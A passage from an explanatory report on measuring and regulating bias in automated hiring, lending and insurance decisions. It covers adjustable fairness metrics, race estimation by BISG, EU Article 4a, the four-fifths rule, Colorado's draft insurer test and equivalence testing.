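To test whether developers could use the measure to correct training data, the team trained six kinds of model on original and corrected versions of three datasets. AIhub reports no case in which the correction significantly reduced performance. Correcting the COMPAS data exactly would have required 182,394 new records, but an approximate method achieved almost the same result with 11,621. These experiments support the correction method, but the team did not test whether managers or judges understand uniform bias better than an impact ratio, which is the claim that matters most for compliance. Independent assessments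 of the measure also seem to be lacking.

Later work by Scarone (2026), *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, makes the measure more useful to a manager by calculating how many records a developer must add or delete to meet a given tolerance. In the example, a property company trains a tenant-screening model on income data in which the uniform bias against non-white women is 70%. Reducing every group's bias to within 5% takes 4,201 new records, or 1,599 new records and 1,059 deletions. However, the method needs a sensible objective. When Scarone set the objective to only finding the smallest dataset that met the tolerance, the method cut one dataset to as few as 24 records and accuracy fell sharply.

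### What can be adjusted

A metric has several settings besides the choice of ratio or difference, and changing any of them can change the result for the hiring tool:

- Groups compared. Splitting group B by sex or age could reveal a larger gap than 0.75, but from fewer people.
- Conditioning variables. Among all applicants the impact ratio is 0.75, but among qualified applicants alone it is 0.94.
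- Weight on each kind of error. If we average the tool's false negative and false positive rates with equal weights, group A does slightly worse (30% against 29.7%). If false negatives, the wrongful rejections, count double, group B does worse (37.5% against 36.7%).
- Confidence level. Courts have asked whether a gap is statistically significant at 10%, 5% or 1%. If the tool had screened half as many applicants with the same rates, the gap would be significant at 10% but not at 5%.
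- Tolerance. Any limit of 0.75 or lower would let the tool pass.

Uniform bias also has an adjustable target, which is the rate a group is expected to reach. Scarone and colleagues let experts set this target above or below the overall rate, for example because they judge that a difference between women and men reflects behaviour and not discrimination. In the 2024 version of the paper, they give the example of a maths-heavy university entrance test, on which arts students might be expected to succeed at a quarter of the overall rate "based on observed historical success rates". Basing targets on historical rates is risky in discrimination cases, because those rates may result from earlier discrimination. If the employer set group B's target at 82% of the overall rate, the measured bias would disappear.

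Economists have long used indices that make such value judgments explicit. Anthony Atkinson's index, published in 1970 to measure income inequality, has a parameter called ε (epsilon) that represents how strongly its user dislikes inequality. Applied to selection rates, the formula is:

Index = 1 − (1/μ) × [Σ s × r^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here μ is the overall rate, r is each group's rate and s is that group's share of applicants. (When ε is 1, the expression in brackets becomes a geometric mean.) The formula gives the single rate for all groups that the user would consider as good as the actual, unequal rates. The index is the percentage by which that rate falls below μ.

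| ε | Equal rate considered just as good | Index | Interviews the user would give up for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 27.3% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 2 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 6 |
| 10 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 30 |
| Approaching infinity | 22.5% | 18.2% | 60 |

With ε at 2, the user would accept six fewer interviews in total if both groups had the same interview rate. As ε grows without limit, only the worst-off group matters, and the index equals the uniform bias of group B. The user would then accept equal rates even if they were achieved only by cutting group A's interviews.

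Anyone using the index must state a value judgment that other metrics leave implicit, but the index would be hard to use in court. It does not show which group is worse off, and results calculated with different values of ε cannot be compared. A judge would also need a reason to prefer an ε of 2 to an ε of 10. Simple rates with a published tolerance are probably better for enforcement, but an index like this could help a regulator choose that tolerance.

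### Choosing the flattering version

One objection to adjustable metrics is that they make it easier to report only the most flattering version, a practice called fairness hacking. The employer with the hiring tool could report 0.90 for rejections, 0.94 among qualified applicants, or a difference of 7.5 points, which is below the ten-point limit that *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes as a research convention with no legal force. All three figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would not learn that the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

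It is best to fix and publish the settings of a fairness test before anyone runs it, so that no one can choose them to get a favorable result. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance for the same reason. The EU's AI Act requires providers to define their metrics in advance but lets them choose which metrics to use. Publishing the settings should do companies little harm, since the settings reveal almost nothing about how a model works. A company should also publish the number of people in each group and the number who succeeded, so that outsiders can calculate any ratios and differences it left out.

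Even when the settings are fixed, a developer can adjust the model until it passes. Raghavan and Kim report that developers commonly run a set of tests, remove the data that contribute to a disparity, rebuild the model and repeat. This can produce a fairer model, but it can also produce one that passes without the developer understanding why the disparity arose. An auditor can reduce the problem by testing on data the developer has never seen.

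A company can also choose a cut-off at which the groups have similar selection rates, even though the ranking strongly favours one of them. That ranking may influence later stages of hiring. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) partly addresses this problem with a measure of the gap to expect at a randomly chosen cut-off. The measure is easy to explain and allows comparisons between models that score people on different scales. Since applicants face the actual cut-off, an auditor should also report the gap there.

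### Who should hold each setting?

Regulators should control the settings that determine what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable, because companies have a stake in these settings. Companies know more about the job or loan in question, so they should be able to propose conditioning variables and add groups. Grazioso and colleagues compare the choice of conditioning variables to the legal question of whether a disadvantage is objectively justified. If the comparison is right, a company should not be able to make that choice alone.

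| Setting | Who should decide | Reason or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome counted, and ratio or difference | Regulator, for each kind of use | The choice can reverse the verdict |
| Groups compared | Regulator sets a minimum list and companies can add to it | Companies know who applies to them |
| Conditioning variables | Company proposes and regulator approves | The company also reports the unconditional result |
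| Weight on each kind of error | Regulator, after consulting the people affected | A company's costs differ from an applicant's |
| Tolerance | Regulator, though companies can be stricter | The company benefits from a loose one |
| Confidence level | Regulator | Demanding stronger proof hides real gaps, especially in small groups |
| Cut-off | Company | It depends on how many people the company can interview or lend to |

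The settings the regulator chooses belong in the standard itself, and those the company chooses belong in a dated document filed before the test. Some settings will need to change as jobs and applicants change. A company that changes a setting could report results under both the old and new settings for the first year, so that an inspector can tell whether the system improved or only the measurement changed.

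## How can bias be measured when group membership is not recorded?

Calculating group B's selection rate requires knowing which applicants belong to it. Many organisations do not have this information. Employers and lenders often avoid asking about race, religion or health, and privacy law restricts what they can do with the answers. Organisations without the data can try to collect it, estimate it or use a test that does not need it.

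Proxies for group membership are hard to find when group membership is not recorded. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives a fictional example based on a real Dutch audit. A government agency pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents, and uses software to pick out possible fraudsters. The software considers only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Ethnicity is not one of these factors, but the agency needs to know the students' ethnicity to find out whether the factors act as proxies for it.

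The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits most uses of "special categories" of personal data, which include four of the six grounds in EU discrimination law: ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias on those grounds is much easier. Explicit consent is an exception to the prohibition, but it is often invalid because people are not free to refuse. A job applicant, for example, may fear that refusing will count against them.

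In the US, whether lenders can record an applicant's race depends on the type of credit. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race when someone applies for credit other than a mortgage, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. For mortgages, a separate statute requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race.

### What Article 4a permits

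Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added in July 2026, lets the provider of a high-risk system use special-category data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10. The GDPR still applies, and the provider must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
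- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The ban on sharing protects individuals but makes independent testing harder. A provider could give an outside auditor the totals for each group, but the auditor could not check them against the underlying records. The deletion rule also makes testing harder, because once the data are deleted, nobody can calculate results for a group the provider had not examined.

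Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Including deployers matters because applicants usually deal with the employer, not the software company. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. However, the extension "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". An employer can therefore avoid learning about a disparity by not collecting the data, although the provider still has its own duty to examine bias.

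The European Commission's original proposal was looser. The European Data Protection Board, which represents national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, responded to it in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension in principle, since undetected bias can do more harm than the data use itself, but raised several objections. The legislature answered these in the article and in the ninth recital, which is reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

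| Objection to the proposal | Final text |
|---|---|
| It weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the extension | Requires strict necessity in every case |
| It left the use of sensitive data too open for systems that are not high-risk, where only sufficiently serious risks should qualify | Lists the kinds of harm that qualify, but sets no separate test of seriousness |
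| It gave no examples of such systems | Gives one: tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
| The word "may" left it unclear whether organisations had a duty to test | States that the extension creates no duty |

The authorities got most of what they asked for. But Article 4a only permits organisations to use the data and does not oblige applicants to supply it. Van Bekkum considers it unclear whether providers will manage to collect the data.

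### Estimating race from names and addresses

American lenders and insurers often estimate race instead. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. US regulators used it in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether estimates could support such serious accusations. Colorado's draft test for life insurers uses a later version, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which adds the person's first name.

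For a person with surname s and first name f who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) / (sum of the same product for every group)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(f | r) is the share of the group with that first name, and P(g | r) is the share of the group who live in that area. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Here is one applicant, with invented numbers:

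| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname who belong to the group | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Members of the group with this first name, per 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Members of the group living in this area, per 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Product of the three numbers | 120 | 420 | 10 |
| Estimated probability (product / 550) | 22% | 76% | 2% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but the first name and the area reverse that.

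Multiplying the figures is valid only if surname, first name and location are unrelated among people of the same race. They are often related. For example, relatives who share a surname may live near each other. Families of Chinese and Indian origin, whom the US census puts in one "Asian" category, have different surnames and may live in different places.

The underlying data are also weaker for minorities. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. For someone whose surname is missing from the files, BISG can use only their location.

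*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the census surname table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. In tests on American voters and religious sects in Lebanon, the method was about as accurate as BISG where both could be used. It could make estimation possible in Europe, where suitable surname tables are rare. The GDPR would still apply, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait are themselves sensitive.

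### What estimates do to the measured gap

An auditor still has to decide how to count someone who is 76% likely to be Black. A common method is to assign each person to their most likely group. Chasalow and colleagues tried this with BISG on Florida voters, whose self-reported race is on record. It overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the two shares by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals, so individual labels are less reliable than the totals. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) also found that relative accuracy was consistently poor for small groups.

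Accurate totals do not guarantee an accurate gap. Suppose an auditor of the hiring tool puts 80 members of group A in group B, and 80 members of group B in group A. The totals remain 800 and 400, and 87% of the labels are correct. But each labelled group is now a mixture, so their selection rates move closer together. Chasalow and colleagues show that, if the errors are otherwise unrelated to the outcome:

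Measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people labelled A who belong to B (10%), and b is the share of people labelled B who belong to A (20%). These labelling errors shrink the measured gap from 7.5 points to 5.25, so a tool that actually fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

| How the auditor counts | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 30% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
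| Likeliest group, errors unrelated to the outcome | 29.3% | 24% | 0.82 |
| Likeliest group, errors related to the outcome | 30.8% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Probabilities as weights, errors unrelated to the outcome | 28.7% | 25.1% | 0.87 |

Labelling errors can also make the measured gap wider than the real one. Suppose the 80 mislabelled members of group B live in wealthy areas where most people belong to group A, and the tool favours those areas. They advance at 30%, while the 80 mislabelled members of group A, who live in poorer areas, advance at 22.5%. The people labelled B then advance at a lower rate than the actual members of group B, and the measured ratio falls to 0.68.

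Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which BISG exaggerated racial disparities and other research in which proxies understated them. They also linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by ZIP code, and found that using estimated race could distort the measured disparity in either direction.

An analyst can instead use the probabilities as weights, counting each person labelled B as, say, 0.8 of a member of group B and each person labelled A as 0.1. This works well for estimating the size of a group, but in the example it makes the gap look even smaller, because every applicant contributes to both groups' rates.

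A better approach is to undo the mixing. If the auditor knows the error rates, the two measured rates give two equations:

0.9 × A + 0.1 × B = 29.25%
0.2 × A + 0.8 × B = 24%

Solving them recovers the true rates of 30% and 22.5%. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies the same idea to BISG probabilities with a statistical model. The model assumes that a surname has no effect on the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are known. This assumption may be reasonable for an insurance premium, but it fails for a résumé screener whose decisions depend on names, which is one of the faults an auditor would most want to find.

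The choice of method can therefore decide whether a company passes. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), commenting on Colorado's draft, warned that the conclusion could change with the census year used or with the choice between single labels and probabilities. A regulator that accepts estimates should fix these choices in advance, along with its other settings, and ask for a range instead of a single figure. Estimates seem good enough to decide which insurers to investigate, but too imprecise to distinguish a ratio of 0.79 from one of 0.81.

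### Alternatives to estimation

BIFSG can't be used to measure bias by disability or sexual orientation, because names and addresses reveal little about either. Other methods cover more characteristics or avoid labelling real people.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | Gaps for any characteristic people are willing to disclose | Gaps among people who do not answer |
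| Trusted third party | The same gaps, without showing the company who belongs to which group | Gaps in groups too small to report without identifying someone |
| Linked official statistics | Gaps for characteristics in public records, such as country of birth | Gaps for characteristics that no public body records |
| Synthetic data | How a tool reacts to a chosen feature | The size of the gap among real applicants |
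| Test applications | Different treatment because of a name or another signal | Disadvantages from features the testers kept the same |

Self-report is usually the best evidence of how people identify, but the people who answer may not be typical of their group. Suppose everyone in group A answers, but only 200 of the 400 people in group B do, including 60 of the 90 whom the tool advances. Group B's measured rate would be 30% instead of 22.5%, which would hide the disparity because group A's rate is also 30%. The employer could detect this by calculating a separate rate for people who did not answer, which here would be 15%.

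A trusted third party, such as a university or a statistics office, could hold the sensitive data, match them to the tool's decisions and return only totals. People may answer more honestly if the employer never sees their answers. But in the EU, Article 4a prevents a provider from passing sensitive data to such a body. The third party could collect the data directly from applicants, but it would probably need its own legal basis, because Article 4a covers only providers and deployers.

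Official statistics are most useful when a statistics office can match individual records, and much less useful when they only give neighbourhood averages. Van Bekkum notes that in the Dutch case, public figures on ethnicity by postcode were probably unsuitable because they describe all residents, not just the students who received grants. Matched records also have limits. A register of birthplaces would count a locally born grandchild of immigrants as part of the majority, even if an employer might assume otherwise from the person's name.

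Synthetic data are artificial records designed to resemble real ones. A developer could generate 1,000 applications with career breaks and 1,000 without, then compare the scores. But to estimate the gap between ethnic groups from that comparison, the developer would need real data on how often each group has career breaks. Providers therefore have a fairly strong argument that synthetic data alone cannot meet their needs under Article 4a.

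Investigators can submit pairs of test applications that are identical except for one signal, usually the name. If applications with one name consistently do better, that is strong evidence of different treatment. The test requires nobody's sensitive data, and outsiders can run it without the company's help. However, a tool that does not use names would pass even if it disadvantaged group B by penalising career breaks.

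### The proposal to end US workforce reports

In July 2026, the EEOC proposed ending yearly workforce reports that date from 1966. About 110,000 private employers file the main one, now called the EEO-1. The commissioners voted 2–1 for the proposal, which also covers similar reports from unions, schools, and state and local governments.

The EEOC's main argument is that the reports may lead employers to favour some groups, either to avoid an investigation or because they mistakenly believe the law requires equal outcomes. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar case against disparate-impact liability. The EEOC also considers it constitutionally suspect to make employers classify people by race when nobody has alleged discrimination. It can still demand records from a particular employer during an investigation, which it considers cheaper and better targeted.

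The EEOC also calls the racial categories arbitrary. The first report did not include people with origins in the Indian subcontinent in any of its four minority groups, and instructions for two later reports counted them as white. The broad categories can also hide differences between groups such as Korean and Indian workers. This is a fair criticism of any bias test that uses the categories, but it is at least as good a reason to use more detailed categories as to use none.

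Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, replied that the reports reveal patterns that individual complaints do not, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026). She also saw no evidence that filing the reports makes employers discriminate. The lawsuits over diversity programmes that the EEOC cites concern companies' own diversity goals, not the reports. In one, a jury could have found that a hospital company dismissed a white male executive because of his race or sex. Former federal officials, quoted in the law firm Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*, say employers would lose industry figures that can give "early-warning signals of potential discrimination".

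The opponents have the stronger case on detection, because the power to demand records is useful only if the agency knows where to look. But the EEO-1 is of limited use for finding biased software because it leaves out applicants. A less prominent part of the proposal would end the duty to record the race and sex of apprenticeship applicants.

The reporting duty remains until the EEOC issues a final rule, which it appears not to have done by early December. But reporting had already stalled because the filing website did not open in May as expected, according to the law firm Littler (2026). Employers may still keep demographic records voluntarily or because state law requires them. If they stop keeping them, an investigator who demands the hiring records may receive only names and addresses, and would have to estimate race from those.

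## How large a disparity is too large?

US law has two traditional ways of deciding whether a measured disparity is large enough to matter. The four-fifths rule depends on the size of the gap, and a test of statistical significance depends on how easily chance could have produced it. The two often give different results, and neither can settle whether a system is lawful.

### The four-fifths rule

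Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The hiring tool in the earlier example has an impact ratio of 0.75, so it fails this test. The 80% threshold comes from a committee that advised California's employment commission on testing in the early 1970s. It was reportedly a compromise between members who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%.

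The agencies described the rule as a practical way to direct their attention to serious gaps, not as a legal definition of discrimination. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices said it had given the courts no more than a "rule of thumb". A gap that passes the rule, such as a ratio of 0.81, can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A gap that fails the rule, such as a ratio of 0.79, may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The agencies are withdrawing the Guidelines, but the four-fifths rule is probably still the best-known tolerance for disparities.

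### Statistical significance

To run a significance test, an auditor assumes that the tool favours neither group, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. American courts often express the result in standard deviations, which measure how much a figure tends to vary by chance.

The practice goes back to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican American. Random selection of 870 people would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, but the county had summoned only 339, about 29 standard deviations too few. The Supreme Court noted that a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random if the gap exceeded "two or three standard deviations". Courts soon applied the same test to hiring. Two standard deviations correspond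 to a p-value of about 0.05, which means that random selection would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20.

For two groups, the number of standard deviations is:

z = (A's rate − B's rate) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p is the selection rate for all applicants, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in groups A and B. For the hiring tool, z is 0.075/0.0273, or about 2.7. The table adds a small employer with a tenth of the applicants and a large employer with a hundred times as many.

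| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance at two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 240 of 800 | 90 of 400 | 0.75 | 2.7 | Fails | Significant |
| Small employer | 24 of 80 | 9 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Fails | Not significant |
| Large employer | 24,000 of 80,000 | 11,600 of 40,000 | 0.97 | 3.6 | Passes | Significant |

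The small employer fails the four-fifths rule on very little evidence. If it had selected one more person from group B, its ratio would have been 0.83. At this size, a tool that favoured neither group would fail the rule close to half the time by chance, counting failures against either group. With 1,200 applicants, that would happen only about 3% of the time.

The large employer's gap is only one percentage point, but chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. Whether such a gap should count depends partly on how one looks at it, because equal rates would mean selecting 400 more people from group B. The issue arose in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), where about 1.3% of Black police officers and 0.3% of white officers failed a hair drug test. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, but a federal appeals court held that the statistically significant gap was enough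 to show a disparate impact.

The result of a significance test depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, so "not significant" often means only that there were too few applicants to tell.

The result also depends on how the auditor calculates chance variation. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that the usual regression formula treats unexplained price differences as random noise. A pricing algorithm has no such noise, since the same customer details always produce the same quote. The chance variation comes from which customers are in the sample. For 34 car insurers in Illinois, the corrected margin of error ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the usual one, so the usual formula could hide a real disparity at one company and exaggerate the evidence at another.

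### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado has proposed a test that combines statistical significance with the size of the disparity, and it is probably the most explicit numerical standard a regulator has drafted for automated decisions. The test would implement a 2021 state law on insurers' use of outside data, such as credit scores, home ownership and purchasing habits. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) defines unfair discrimination to include using data or models that correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a "disproportionately negative outcome" for the group. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and costs. The statute gives no figure for either condition, but it requires the insurance commissioner to adopt rules on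 testing.

The draft rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, appeared in September 2023. Each year, a life insurer that used such data would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then take these steps:

1. Test approvals for significance. The insurer compares the approval rates of Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. It may adjust for policy type, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If no p-value is below 0.05, the testing of approvals ends.
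2. Check the size of the gap. If a significant gap is smaller than five percentage points, the testing of approvals also ends.
3. Test premiums. The insurer checks whether each group's price per $1,000 of cover differs significantly from the price for white policyholders. If it does, the insurer checks whether the price is at least 5% above the average for all policies.
4. Test each variable. If approvals or premiums reach the limit, the insurer builds two models of the outcome, one with estimated race and one without. It then compares the coefficient, or weight, that each outside variable has in the two models. If the coefficients differ, the variable and any model that uses it count as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem.

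The steps for approvals fit together fairly well. If the three employers in the table were insurers, and adjusting for age and the other factors changed nothing, only the one with the hiring tool's figures would go on to test its variables. Huang and Hooker object that a large dataset makes even negligible disparities significant, but the five-point condition mostly prevents this problem. Their objection about small datasets is stronger, because the small insurer would stop at the first step despite having the same 7.5-point gap.

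A limit of five percentage points, like any limit on differences, is also generous when one outcome is rare. An insurer could refuse 9.5% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants without having to test further.

The premium test has a more technical flaw, because it uses two comparison groups. Suppose 80% of policyholders are white and pay $2.00 per $1,000 of cover, while 20% are Black and pay $2.12. Black policyholders pay 6% more than white policyholders but only 4.7% more than the average of $2.02, so the insurer would pass. If half the policyholders were Black, the insurer could charge them 10% more than white policyholders and still pass, because their premiums would raise the average. Huang and Hooker interpret the limit differently, as a gap from white policyholders equal to 5% of the average premium. On that reading, the first insurer would have to test its variables. A numerical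 standard should be worded so that it allows only one of these readings.

The variable test is the draft's weakest part. The American Academy of Actuaries told the Division that adding any variable to a regression often changes the coefficients of the others, because the calculation estimates them all together. If a credit score is even slightly correlated with race, adding race to the model will usually change the score's coefficient in some decimal place. The draft sets no minimum change, so an insurer that reaches this step is almost certain to fail it.

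Huang and Hooker show how much a minimum would matter. They count a change in a coefficient only if it is statistically significant and larger than 10% of the original value, a threshold they present as their own judgement. In the Illinois data, adding a marker for areas where most residents were not white significantly changed the coefficient on an area's average claims cost at all 34 insurers, but changed it by more than 10% at only 16. Under the wording of Colorado's draft, a variable like this would count as discriminatory at all 34 if it came from outside data.

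None of the draft's steps compares a disparity with the insurer's losses or costs, although the statute makes that comparison part of the definition of unfair discrimination. Under the draft, an insurer could show that a variable predicts deaths accurately and still have to remedy its effect.

### Comments, counterproposals and waivers

The American Academy of Actuaries supported testing in principle but did not propose its own threshold. It asked how the rule would work for small insurers, including fraternal societies, which might have too few applicants of each race for a statistically significant result. It also questioned why insurers could adjust for tobacco use but not for health history, which affects the price of life insurance.

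In June 2024 the industry's trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers, presented an alternative draft. According to Xin and colleagues, it gave insurers more choice over the outcomes they tested, the factors they adjusted for and the method of estimating race. It also changed what the test measured by adjusting for the model's own output, which looks like a serious weakness. Suppose a model gives Black applicants worse scores and the insurer sets premiums strictly by score. People with the same score pay the same premium whatever their race, so the regression would show no disparity, however biased the scores were.

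The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) also commented on this draft. In July, it asked what "model outcome" meant and suggested that the rule look only for variables "materially" contributing to a disparity, which would fix the worst flaw in the Division's version. It also doubted whether Colorado had enough life insurance applications to produce significant results for each product. In a second letter that September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) called premiums a generally poor outcome to test, because they depend on many factors outside the models, and again asked for provisions on sample size.

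The Division has adopted neither draft. A separate rule requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in annual reports, but the Division waived that requirement in October 2024 because it had not specified any tests. A year later, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to reports due in December 2025 and told life insurers to expect the requirement to apply after that.

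ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the latest version of the bulletin, from 10 June 2026, extends the waiver to car and health insurers and keeps it in force until the Division adopts testing rules. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) explains that amended rules require life, car and health insurers to remedy any unfair discrimination they detect through the Division's testing requirements. As of early December, five years after the statute passed, the Division appears not to have adopted those requirements, so insurers have no official test for the discrimination they must remedy.

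### Making the company show that the gap is small

A company passes a significance test unless there is strong enough evidence of a disparity, so a company with little data usually passes. Equivalence testing reverses this by requiring positive evidence of similarity. Drug regulators use it to check that a generic medicine works like the original, and Huang and Hooker propose the same approach for fairness audits.

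The regulator first sets a tolerance, say five percentage points. The auditor then calculates a confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. There are three possible results:

- Pass: the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- Fail: the whole interval lies outside it.
- Insufficient information: the interval crosses the limit.

For the hiring tool, the 95% interval for the gap is 7.5 ± 1.96 × 2.64 points, or about 2 to 13 points. The true gap might be within the tolerance or more than twice the tolerance.

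| | Measured gap | 95% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test at five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 7.5 points | 2.3 to 12.7 | Disparity | Insufficient information |
| Small employer | 7.5 points | −8.9 to 23.9 | No disparity found | Insufficient information |
| Large employer | 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | Disparity | Pass |

(A negative gap favours group B.) Equivalence testing works better for the large employer than significance testing does, because more data make it easier for a system with a small gap to pass. It is also less misleading for the small employer, because it shows that 120 applicants are too few to determine whether the gap is small enough.

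Whether the hiring tool passes depends on who bears the burden of proof. Its measured gap is above the five-point tolerance, but neither the employer nor an opponent can prove whether the true gap is too. The tool would fail an equivalence test, which presumes that the gap is too large unless the data show otherwise. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test with the opposite presumption, which the tool would pass with the same data and tolerance.

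Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation, which calls for few false accusations, from screening, which calls for few missed violations. A regulator could reasonably use a sensitive test to choose which companies to investigate and one less prone to false positives before penalising any of them.

Huang and Hooker argue that the company should have to prove the gap is small because it controls the system. It can also collect more data, which a rejected applicant cannot. An equivalence test would also benefit companies, since a significance test can never confirm that a fair system is fair. But under Title VII the claimant has to prove the disparity first, so an equivalence test would suit a licence or certificate better than an American employment lawsuit. It could also strengthen the constitutional objection to disparate-impact liability,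 because a company that cannot prove its gap is small may be tempted to adjust its decisions by race.

Some companies already use this kind of test voluntarily. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes an audit of software that handles requests for health insurers to approve treatment in advance. The audit finds no meaningful disparity only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in error rates lies within five percentage points of zero. The company chose that tolerance as the smallest difference it considered material.

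Equivalence testing still requires choosing a good tolerance. Huang and Hooker compared the Illinois insurers' quotes for the same imaginary driver in different areas, adjusting for average claims costs and for whether the area was in Chicago. Quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where most residents were not white. With a tolerance of 5% of the average premium, or about $18.50, all 34 insurers failed the test.

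The paper also required price ratios to stay within the 0.80 limit borrowed from employment law. The published intervals imply that under this limit alone, 17 insurers would have passed, nine would have failed and eight would have had insufficient information. The data cover areas instead of individual customers, and the insurance industry disputes the measure of claims costs, so the results are weak evidence about any one insurer. But they show that moving from a 5% tolerance to the four-fifths limit can clear half of the insurers.

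### Small firms and small groups

Small firms rarely have enough applicants for a significance test to detect a disparity or for an equivalence test to show that any disparity is within tolerance. Suppose the hiring tool advanced 27.5% of each group. With 1,200 applicants, the 95% interval for the gap would run from −5.4 to 5.4 points, so the tool would fail a five-point tolerance despite having no measured gap. Huang and Hooker use a 90% interval, which is standard for equivalence tests. That interval would run from −4.5 to 4.5 points, so the tool would pass.

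Chance usually produces some gap, so a company needs more applicants. A company using an even-handed tool would need about 3,100 applicants to have an 80% chance of passing with the 90% interval if a third of them belonged to group B, and about 7,600 if a tenth did. Few small employers will ever have that many. A rule that treated insufficient information as failure would penalise companies for being small, and could make them wary of using any tool whose results they have to report.

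Treating insufficient information as a pass would be just as bad, because the test would seldom protect members of small minorities. Huang and Hooker recommend collecting more data or following an escalation procedure fixed in advance. The Uniform Guidelines offer a useful precedent, since they allow evidence from a longer period, or from another employer that used the same procedure in a similar way, when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

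Software makes this kind of pooling easier. Two employers using the same version and settings should get the same score for the same applicant, whereas two managers may judge that applicant differently. The vendor could combine employers' results, or run the tool on a large set of past applications. A small employer could then rely on the vendor's test, provided that its own applicants and cut-off were similar to those in the test. If the employer had changed the settings, the pooled result might not show a disparity caused by those changes.

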